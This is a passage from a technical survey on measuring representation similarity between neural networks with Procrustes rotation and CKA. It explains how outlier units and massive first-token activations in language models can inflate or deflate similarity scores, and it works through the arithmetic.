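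Across five target languages, with 870 country pairs each, the rotated activations raised the probability of the source country's capital in 66% to 85% of cases. The ceiling, measured with activations from the target model's own run on the source country, was 76% to 98%. Random vectors with matching mean and covariance scored near 50%, and unrotated English activations scored lower than that. The rotations were fitted on averaged sentence vectors, so this experiment applied them to a new task and at a new position in the text.

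That is good evidence that the rotation preserves usable content, but the abstract's claim that the intervention flips the prediction to the English model's answer is too strong. A case counts as a success if the source country's capital becomes any more likely, even if the original capital remains the top answer. Zhou and colleagues applied a stricter check when they rejected the linear map, which raised the probability of both capitals and often raised the original's more. Their headline rates for the rotation use the looser measure.

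They also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each target language. With a fixed starting layer, the English–German rate was 80% instead of 85%. The same rotations also beat random vectors on six other kinds of fact, though the two 95% confidence intervals overlap for one of them, the composers of musical works.

### Why a rotation can be enough

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved a guarantee that helps explain these results. If two networks nearly agree on the dot products between inputs, some rotation must bring their activations close together. For two layers of n units, if ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ is at most ε, then the Procrustes distance satisfies

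d ≤ (2n)^¼ √ε

In its Bures form, the Procrustes distance d is at most the Frobenius norm of K_X^½ − K_Y^½, where K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ are the kernel matrices. This difference of square roots has at most 2n nonzero singular values, so the sum of their squares is at most √(2n) times the square root of the sum of their fourth powers. A known inequality for matrix square roots bounds that last square root by ‖K_X − K_Y‖, which is at most ε. Therefore d² ≤ √(2n) ε.

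The result does not require centred data or depend on the smallest singular value of X. Some earlier bounds divide by that value, so they become useless when a direction has almost no variance. Maystre and colleagues give an example that reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter bound holds in general.

The bound is a weak practical guarantee for wide layers. Suppose every vector has length 1 and 768 coordinates, and the typical error in a dot product is 0.01. The bound then allows an average squared distance of 0.39 after rotation, compared with 2 for perpendicular vectors. With a typical error of 0.05, it allows 1.96, which is almost no guarantee. The actual distances among the seven text-embedding models that the team compared were well below the bound.

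These models turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can match queries with documents. The team fitted the rotation on 10,000 documents, then embedded the queries with one model and the documents with another. Search across the two models failed almost completely without the rotation but worked once it was applied. On two of three test collections, a stronger query model could improve the results even though the document vectors stayed the same.

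An unrestricted linear map had a smaller fitting error by construction, but the rotation usually gave better search results, especially when the query model was the stronger one. With a weaker query model, the unrestricted map sometimes helped. This fits the pattern in the monolingual models. The rotation keeps the source model's geometry, which is useful if that geometry is good.

### Transferring a fine-tuning update

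*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) uses the rotation to move changes in weights, whereas the earlier examples moved activations. A task vector is the change in a model's weights after fine-tuning for a task. The paper's method, THESEUS, adapts one model's task vector to another model that may have a different width.

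For each layer it fits two Procrustes maps from the source model to the target, T_in for the layer's inputs and T_out for its outputs. If τ_A is the source model's weight change, the target's is

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

From right to left, this converts the target's input into the source model's coordinates, applies the source's update and converts the result back. (The paper prints the two transposes the other way round, which does not fit the matrix shapes it defines.)

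Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates from one image model to a wider one and measured average accuracy on eight classification tasks. They needed only unmodified copies of both models and some sample images to fit the maps.

| Wider image model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No update | 58.8% |
| Source update padded with zeros | 58.5% |
| Random update sent through fitted maps (5 batches) | 58.9% |
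| Update from unrestricted least squares (5 batches) | 56.8% |
| THESEUS (5 batches) | 66.6% |
| THESEUS (50 batches) | 69.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 90.4% |

The best transfer gained 10.7 points, about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. The random-update control shows that the maps alone do not improve accuracy. Gains ranged from 25 points for reading house numbers to less than one for recognising car models, where the target was already good.

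Between two models of the same size with different pre-training data, the transfer recovered nearly half of the fine-tuning gain. Adding the source update without rotation gained only 0.3 points. The method also helped with language models. With 20 batches of data, transfer from a larger T5 text model to a smaller one raised the average score of a simple classifier trained on the smaller model's frozen activations from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, the improvement was 3.9 points.

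Unrestricted least squares was unstable. With a single batch of 32 images, it cut accuracy to 42.4%, well below the accuracy with no update. The sample has almost no variance in some directions, and inverting the activation matrix can magnify those directions enormously. A rotation may still point a poorly measured direction the wrong way, but it cannot magnify it, which limits the damage.

### Image networks from different seeds

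In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues used a linear map to join the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another, then measured the combined network's accuracy. When they trained the map to preserve the second network's output, the combined network on one architecture was almost as accurate as the original. When they fitted the map by least squares on the activations, accuracy was clearly lower and collapsed at several layers. A Procrustes rotation did as well as unrestricted least squares in the later layers. They also found that similarity scores did not reliably predict the combined network's accuracy.

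Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, examined four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They fitted a reordering of units, a rotation and an unrestricted linear map between networks trained from different seeds, then measured how well the mapped activations correlated with the other network's activations on held-out images. Reordering gave the lowest correlations and the linear map the highest, but the rotation was nearly as good as the linear map. Agreement fell with depth. This correlation and the Procrustes similarity s are different measures, so their values cannot be compared directly.

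Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether individual units matter by randomly rotating one network before looking for the best reordering of units. The scores nearly always fell. For one network on ImageNet, the highest score at any layer dropped from 0.72 to 0.58. The paper reports falls of up to 202%, but a positive score can't lose more than 100% of its original value and stay positive. The percentages make sense if they are relative to the score after rotation, in which case a 202% fall means the original score was about three times as high. Unit axes in these networks therefore carry shared information that a comparison up to rotation ignores. The team found no comparable effect in vision transformers.

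During training on ImageNet, most of the final Procrustes alignment appeared within the first epoch, or pass through the data, well before the networks were accurate. Shared image statistics and architecture may therefore account for much of it. When Kapoor and colleagues switched to 17 altered versions of the ImageNet pictures, the early layers remained aligned but the deeper ones became less aligned, so a high score on familiar images may not hold on unfamiliar ones.

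### What each study counted as success

"Aligned" has several meanings in these studies. It may mean that the rotated activations are easy to reconstruct, that they land nearest the right item, or that they make another network behave in a certain way.

| Study | What counted as success | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| McCann, reconstruction | A borrowed dictionary rebuilds the activations | The same word may activate different features |
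| McCann, features | The same features fire on the same words | The model may not use those features |
| Zhou and colleagues, retrieval | The correct translation is nearest | The leftover error may be large |
| Zhou and colleagues, patching | The source country's capital becomes more likely | The model's top answer may not change |
| Maystre and colleagues | Relevant documents rank highly | Errors may remain that do not affect the ranking |
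| Rinaldi and colleagues | The target model becomes more accurate | Most of the fine-tuning gain may not transfer |
| Csiszárik and colleagues | The joined network stays accurate | A trained map may compensate for real differences |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Mapped and real activations correlate | Later layers may not be able to use them |

These criteria also respond differently to a few very large directions. Explained variance sums squared errors, so a dictionary that reconstructs only the largest directions can score close to 1. Firing correlations weight every feature equally, regardless of how much variance it explains. Cosine retrieval falls in between, because a large direction counts heavily in every cosine but cannot help find a translation if all sentences have nearly the same value on it. In the patching and fine-tuning tests, the outcome depends on how later layers use each direction,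 which its size does not determine.

The behavioural results are therefore the strongest evidence that a rotation captures a real similarity between the networks. Outliers can inflate the reconstruction scores more easily than the other results. The size of this effect could depend on how large the largest units and directions are in practice.

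## Which units, inputs and directions are extreme, and by how much?

Many language models have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest. Their effect on a Procrustes fit depends on where they are in the activation matrix and whether they vary across inputs.

### Columns, rows and directions

"Outlier" can refer to a unit, an input or a direction. An outlier unit is a column whose values are far larger or more variable than those of other columns. An outlier input is a row with a far larger norm than the other rows. In a language model, each row usually belongs to one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A dominant direction carries a large share of the total variance, but it may be spread across many units.

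The table shows two small activation matrices before and after rotation by the matrix R used earlier, whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Input | Outlier unit | The same, rotated | Outlier input | The same, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 1) | (11.2, 16.6) | (20, 0) | (12, 16) |
| 2 | (−20, 1) | (−12.8, −15.4) | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | (20, −1) | (12.8, 15.4) | (0, −1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
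| 4 | (−20, −1) | (−11.2, −16.6) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In the first matrix, unit 1 is 20 times larger than unit 2. After the rotation, the two units are of similar size, so neither stands out as an outlier. The squared singular values are still 1,600 and 4, so one direction carries 99.8% of the variance both before and after the rotation. This direction, rather than the unit itself, affects the Procrustes distance.

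In the second matrix, the first row has length 20 and the others have length 1, and no rotation changes that. A long row also forces a dominant direction, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the largest value that ‖Xu‖² can take for any vector u of length 1. If we point u along the long row x₀, we get

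σ₁² ≥ ‖x₀‖² + Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

where the sum runs over the other rows and θᵢ is the angle between row i and x₀. For the second matrix the right-hand side is 400 + 1, out of a total of 403. The reverse does not hold, because the first matrix has a dominant direction although all its rows are equally long.

### Outlier units in BERT and its relatives

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for outlier units in BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation step that has a learned scale and a learned offset for every unit. They counted a unit as an outlier if its scale and offset both lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. Two of the 768 units in BERT-base qualified, units 308 and 381.

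Copies of BERT-base from two different repositories had outlier units at different positions and with different signs. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, examined another training run and found the outliers at positions 218 and 674. Two runs can therefore both have outlier units that do not line up until we align the networks.

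Puccetti and colleagues also found that values at units 308 and 381 correlate with a token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than values at random units do. They found similar outliers in a vision transformer but none in a protein model or an audio model. They suggest that the last two lack outliers because their vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens.

A few such units can dominate a similarity measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of random token pairs into contributions from each unit. In two late layers of XLNet, another model from BERT's generation, one unit supplied over 99% of the average similarity. In BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities after removing a single unit explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones.

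The number and variance of outlier units differ widely between models. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, defined an outlier as a unit with at least five times the average variance. The largest variance was about 3,512 in GPT-2 and 4.9 in BERT. Across all their tasks and random seeds, they found 4 different outlier units in Pythia-70m, the model that McCann aligned, compared with 62 in BERT. They examined one vector per sentence in fine-tuned models, so they may have missed larger values at other tokens or in the middle layers.

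### Massive activations at a few tokens

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a more extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The largest activation they recorded in LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, compared with a median size of 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two units, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In a short text, at most four of about 40,000 activations were massive. These massive activations appeared suddenly at layer 2 and kept almost the same values until layer 30.

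Which tokens have massive activations depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them, while in Mixtral-8x7B, words such as "and" and "of" can have them too.

A massive activation is a single entry in the matrix. It makes its row an outlier input, but nearly all the other entries in its column may be ordinary. Earlier work described "outlier features", which are units with large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found both kinds of outlier in the same models. LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of these were the units that hold massive activations.

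Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 more recent open models on the same 5,000 texts in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. The table gives some of their results. The last column is the median activation size at the token with the peak.

| Model | Largest activation | Median at that token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 |
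| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |

In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the residual stream, the part of a transformer where comparison up to rotation is best justified. Larger models within a family usually had larger peaks, but peaks differed much more between families. Qwen3.5 models peaked in the hundreds or low thousands at sizes where Qwen3 models reached tens of thousands.

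Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. This result comes from only two pairs of models, and Chen and colleagues caution that other differences in training could explain it.

The Gemma values can also be too large for float16, a 16-bit number format that cannot hold anything above about 65,500. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes Gemma-3 activations overflowing to infinity. Activations recorded in float16 could therefore form a matrix with no usable SVD.

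### One direction or hundreds?

Peak values do not show how the variance is distributed. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used principal component analysis to count the directions needed to explain a given share of the total variance. These are some of their results for middle layers.

| Model | Units | Directions for 50% | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
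| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 451 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 |

Li and Subramani connect the collapse to very large activations. They saw values near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Llama-3-8B does have extreme activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a very large activation at the first token in almost all of its layers. Li and Subramani probably missed it because they recorded activations only at nouns, verbs and adjectives. The Llama and Gemma tokenizers normally put a special start marker before the text, so no real word is in first position. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally do not, so the opening word of a sentence gets the massive activation. Li and Subramani did not test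 this explanation, but if it is right, much of the contrast in the table comes from which tokens were included in the matrix.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also showed that the first token causes the collapse. In Llama-3-8B, they removed only the first feed-forward block's contribution to that token. The entropy of the squared singular values, which is near zero when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, whereas it fell to 0.02 bits in the intact model.

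### What centring removes

How much centring removes depends on how many of the compared inputs share the extreme value. Suppose a unit has the value c at a fraction p of the inputs and is near zero at the rest. Its average is pc, and its variance is

p(1 − p)c²

If a unit has the same value at every input, p is 1 and the variance is zero, so centring removes its influence completely, however large c is. MAE ViT-L, an image model that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, comes close to this case, because its unit 927 is uniformly large across tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found a unit with an average of 180, while the other units averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Centring would remove the 180 but not the unit's variation around it, which was also unusually high.

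Centring removes almost none of the variance from a value that occurs only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. If they occur once in a sequence of 4,096 tokens, they add about 2,150 to the total variance. If the model's 4,096 units otherwise have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which fits the median size of 0.2, the remaining activations add only about 370 in total. The first token would then account for about 85% of the variance, all of it in a single direction.

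Comparing only first tokens, taken from many texts, makes the value nearly constant but does not solve the problem. The larger activation still has a standard deviation of 141 across texts. That is small next to 2,557, but its square is about 20,000, far more than the 370 from ordinary activations. In LLaMA2-13B the standard deviation is only 14.6, so centring would work much better there.

When activations are averaged over the tokens in each sentence before the comparison, as Zhou and colleagues did, a first-token value of c contributes c/T to the average for a sentence of T tokens. For c = 2,557, that is about 256 in a sentence of ten tokens and 128 in one of twenty. After centring, a model with such activations would still have a large direction that mostly reflects sentence length.

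Centring does not remove values that depend on token frequency either, unless all the compared tokens are about equally common.

### Where the extreme values come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. These blocks multiply two functions of their input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected unit the output is approximately

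λ(s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. The affected units share almost the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. The residual stream carries these values forward until a late block adds values of the opposite sign and cancels them.

The first token triggers this so reliably because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map pushes it towards s. When the team placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text, more than 98% of these items produced massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to a single unit in the input of the feed-forward block. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also locates the origin in one layer and finds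 that the direction stays stable after that layer.

These tokens also receive a lot of attention. The attention weights in a standard transformer must add up to 1, so a component has to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to attend to. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned target for this weight. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations.

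Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models to see which design choices matter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Training setup | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra normalisation, with only queries and keys normalised on input | 92 | 10.0 |
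| Learned gate on each attention head | 186 | 10.1 |

Large activations are therefore not necessary for good predictions. The role of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, is less clear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay, but the largest activation in the table more than tripled without it.

Another suspected cause is the Adam optimiser, which treats each coordinate separately and so favours the unit axes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, and which did not develop the usual outliers. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), changing the optimiser was not enough on its own, so the full method added other safeguards. The survey also describes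 a training penalty that reduced peaks from over 10,000 to below 20.

A model with no outlier unit could still have a very long first-token vector spread over thousands of units, so small coordinates alone do not show that the problem for Procrustes alignment has gone. To rule out such a vector, researchers would need to report these models' row lengths and singular values as well as their largest activations.

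### What happens when researchers delete them

Existing models depend heavily on their massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero at one layer of LLaMA2-7B. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did not hurt performance.

When the team instead replaced the massive activations with their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. Performance therefore depends on these large average values but little on how the activations vary from text to text. The dominant direction they create mainly separates a few special tokens from all the others.

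BERT's two outlier units also affect its performance. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both by setting 48 parameters to zero, out of the model's 110 million. The loss on predicting missing words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling random pairs of units raised it only to 2.31. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy dropped by 28 points. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a drop of 26 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the units before fine-tuning BERT for the task, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so the rest of the network could largely compensate.

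Timkey and van Schijndel found that the size of a unit's activations is a poor measure of the unit's importance. They set one unit at a time to zero in a late layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The units that dominated cosine similarity had much less influence on the predictions than on the similarity. This is compatible with the damage Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT, because they disabled the units in every layer at once.

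In some models an extreme unit contains information about a specific task. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned models on five yes-or-no tasks, then tried to predict the answers from the single unit with the highest variance. Average accuracy was 79.7% in GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the whole model, and 69.4% in BERT, compared with 83.6%. Fine-tuning may have put this information in that unit, so the result may not hold for models that have only been pre-trained. But in a comparison of fine-tuned GPT-2 models, dropping the most extreme unit could discard much of what they had learned about the task.

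## How much of the similarity score can a few extreme directions produce?

One shared direction can produce almost all of the Procrustes similarity between two networks that otherwise have nothing in common. A large direction present in only one network can push the score close to zero even when the networks match in every other direction. Both errors can occur when the rotation Q aligns every shared direction correctly.

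### The arithmetic of one large direction

Suppose two networks each have two units and process the same four inputs. The table gives one network, X, and two possible versions of the other, all centred.

| Input | X | Y with the same large unit | Y without a large unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (0, −1) |

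The squared entries of X add up to 40, and unit 1 accounts for 36 of that, or 90%. When Y has the same large unit, its second unit is still uncorrelated with X's second unit. YᵀX then has 36 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so its nuclear norm is 36 and s = 36/40 = 0.9.

For the general case, scale both matrices to Frobenius norm 1. Let p be the fraction of the variance in the shared direction, and let r be the Procrustes similarity of what remains after we remove that direction and rescale. The remainder of each network is uncorrelated with the shared direction, so YᵀX splits into two separate blocks. One contributes p to the nuclear norm and the other contributes (1 − p)r:

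s = p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.9 and r = 0, the score is 0.9 even though nothing outside the extreme directions matches. We can also solve the formula for r. If p = 0.9, a reported similarity of 0.92 implies a similarity of r = 0.2 outside those directions.

Here, two networks share a direction if their activations along it rise and fall together across the inputs. That direction may be a single unit in one network and a mixture of 500 units in the other, because the fit rotates one onto the other.

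Now take the version of Y without a large unit. Its second unit is identical to that of X, so the networks agree on everything except the large direction. The nuclear norm of YᵀX is 4 and the two Frobenius norms are √40 and 2, which gives s = 0.32. In general, if only one network has the extreme direction and the rest is identical,

s = √(1 − p)

With p = 0.99, the score is 0.1 because X is scaled to norm 1. The large direction accounts for nearly all of that norm, so the ordinary directions of X become much smaller than their counterparts in Y, and a rotation cannot stretch them back.

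Real pairs usually fall between these extremes. If the large direction holds a fraction p of the variance in one network and q in the other, and the correlation between the two patterns across inputs has size c, then

s = c√(pq) + r√((1 − p)(1 − q))

provided that neither large pattern is correlated with the other network's remainder. Two networks with identical patterns throughout score only 0.77 if p is 0.99 and q is 0.5. If both have a direction with 90% of the variance but the two patterns are unrelated, the score is at most 0.1.

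Values of p this high occur, for example, in the middle layers of the GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B models that Li and Subramani measured. Two language models are also likely to share that direction if it comes from the first token, because both then have one very large value at the start of each text and small values elsewhere.

In the earlier estimate for LLaMA2-7B, the first token accounted for about 85% of the variance. Two models like that would score at least 0.85 even if their other activations were unrelated. Comparing one of them with an otherwise identical model without massive activations would give a score of about 0.39. This could also explain why a borrowed dictionary in McCann's experiments reconstructed activations almost perfectly while its features fired on different words.

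In practice, r is never zero, because fitting a rotation always produces some accidental agreement. For two random matrices with 10,000 inputs and 512 units, r is about 0.19, so a shared direction with half the variance would give a score of about 0.6 instead of 0.5. The baseline can be much higher with fewer inputs. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, computed several scores for statistically independent data. Linear CKA covered nearly its whole range depending on the numbers of inputs and dimensions, with almost perfect alignment in some settings.

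### Linear CKA squares the weights

Linear CKA, the most common alternative to Procrustes similarity, is far more sensitive to large directions. For centred matrices it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where all the norms are Frobenius norms. The numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of YᵀX. Squaring makes little difference when all directions are of similar size, but it nearly eliminates the small ones when one is much larger.

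Suppose the shared direction holds half of the variance in each network, and each network spreads the other half evenly over 100 directions unrelated to those of the other network, so that each holds a share of 0.005. The squared share of the large direction is 0.25, and the squared shares of the 100 small directions add up to 0.0025. CKA is therefore 0.25/0.2525, or about 0.99, while the Procrustes similarity is 0.5.

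The table extends this example to other values of p. In the last two columns, only one network has the large direction, and both have the same 100 smaller directions.

| Variance in the large direction | Shared, rest unrelated: Procrustes | Shared, rest unrelated: CKA | In one network only, rest identical: Procrustes | In one network only, rest identical: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
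| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

CKA makes both errors when the direction has a smaller share of the variance. A direction with a tenth of the variance, which few people would call dominant, is enough to raise CKA to 0.55.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* tested the difference on five sets of monkey brain recordings. The team replaced one principal component of the data with random noise of the same variance, then compared the result with the original. As their derivation predicted, Procrustes similarity fell in proportion to the component's variance, and CKA fell in proportion to the square of that variance. In the example with half the variance in one direction, randomising one of the 100 small directions would lower Procrustes similarity by 0.005 and CKA by 0.0001.

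The same team also started from pure noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its score against a recording. The smaller components appeared only at very high scores when the team maximised CKA, but much earlier when it maximised the angular form of the Procrustes score. On one recording, artificial data with a CKA near 1 still lacked task information that a decoder could read from the real data.

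They found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA on the recording they examined, but not the reverse. This is compatible with the proof in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that high linear CKA forces the Procrustes error to be small, because the proof concerns CKA scores very close to 1. In the example above, a CKA of 0.99 was not close enough.

### Deleting the small directions

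Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a network's activations they could delete before each similarity score changed noticeably. They removed principal components, smallest first, from the 768-unit last layer of BERT-base and compared the reduced activations with the originals at each step. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a sentence was positive or negative, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

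They used the average dissimilarity between BERT models trained from different random seeds as the threshold for a noticeable change. Besides CKA and Procrustes, they tested PWCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeded the seed difference | Classifier accuracy at that point |
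|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 0% | 80% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA passed its threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components were left and the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The formulas predict this. If the deleted components hold a share q of the variance, the Procrustes similarity to the original is √(1 − q), while CKA is the square root of the share of *squared* variances that remains. Deleting all 100 small directions from the earlier example would remove half of the variance but leave CKA at 0.995.

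PWCCA did best here but failed another test. Its distance between layer 7 of one BERT and layer 7 of a BERT trained from another seed was larger than its distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the first network. A useful score has to be sensitive to lost information without being this sensitive to the random seed.

Ding and colleagues therefore also tested whether the scores correspond to differences in behaviour. They collected sets of activations that differed in seed, layer or number of deleted components, and took the most accurate set as a reference. For each score, they correlated the other sets' distances from the reference with their differences in accuracy from it. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings are identical.

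| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT seed and layer | Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT seed and deleted components | Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
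| BERT pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network seed and layer | CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image network seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes is the most consistent of the three, but CKA scores slightly higher on four of the eight rows. The largest gap between the two is in the test with deleted components, which was designed to change the low-variance directions. None of the scores predicted well which seed would do well on antonyms, numbers or corrupted images.

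The language results also come from BERT, whose outlier units are far milder than those of GPT-2. If one direction held 90% of a model's variance, we could delete every other direction and the Procrustes similarity to the original would still be 0.95. The good record of Procrustes on BERT is weak evidence that it would work well on such a model.

### Moving a few points

A single long row can have the same effect as a large unit. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, copied it, and moved some of the points in the copy by a distance c in one direction. They proved that as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches a fixed limit. If only one point of average length moves, out of m points, that limit is about

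√R / m

where R is the participation ratio of the original activations, an estimate of how many directions their variance is spread over. With 10,000 points and R = 25, CKA falls towards 0.0005, although 9,999 of the points have not moved relative to each other.

Davari and colleagues confirmed the drop on the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In another test, they shifted the activations of a whole class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, but the same linear classifier still classified both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy.

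They suggest using Procrustes alongside CKA. Procrustes similarity falls more slowly than CKA as the point moves away, but it still approaches 1/√m for m points, which is 0.01 for 10,000 points. If the point moves 100 times the typical row length, it accounts for half of the variance, and Procrustes similarity is about 0.71, compared with about 0.20 for CKA.

Davari and colleagues acknowledge that a single image's representation has to move very far before CKA collapses. Such an outlier may be unusual in image networks, but the figures given earlier for LLaMA2-7B imply a first-token vector about 150 times as long as an ordinary one.

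Soares and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2% of the points moved in random directions, both in artificial data and in activations from a vision transformer. CKA eventually dropped to nearly zero. So did two scores based on nearest neighbours, because they found neighbours by dot product, which can make one very long vector a neighbour of almost every point. Neighbour-based scores are therefore still vulnerable to outliers if the underlying distance is sensitive to length. The researchers' own score is based on whether both networks agree, for random triplets of inputs, on which of two inputs is closer to the third. It stayed near 0.94, roughly the share of triplets that contained no moved point.

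A network can also learn to produce such shifts. Davari and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier to keep its original outputs while matching an arbitrary table of CKA values between its layers. In separate tests, they made all the layers look alike, made them all look different, and made the table show a Christmas tree and a carrot. Accuracy was 85.9% before the changes and at least 85.3% after each one. In the network whose layers had all become similar, they found that a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest, although the training objective did not specify this shift.

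*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) limits the influence of extreme units by removing the five with the highest variance before computing CKA on language models. This deals with large single units but would miss a dominant direction spread across many units.

### Blue backgrounds and white backgrounds

Both kinds of error can arise unintentionally in the same networks. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied very deep or wide image networks in which dozens of consecutive layers had almost identical CKA profiles. The first principal component explained most of the variance in those layers.

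A small group of images was responsible, with values on the first component orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. A plain blue picture produced even larger activations in the first network, but a plain white one did not.

Nguyen and colleagues then left out the 10% of images with the largest values and computed CKA again. The block of similar layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined, so the high similarity between layers had come from those images. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

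In comparisons between training runs, the same images had the opposite effect. The affected layers looked very different because one network's largest direction responded to blue backgrounds and the other's to white ones. The team used CKA throughout, but Procrustes would have a similar problem. If such a direction held 80% of the variance in each network and the two directions' activation patterns were unrelated, the Procrustes similarity would be 0.2 even if everything else were identical.

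### The first token again

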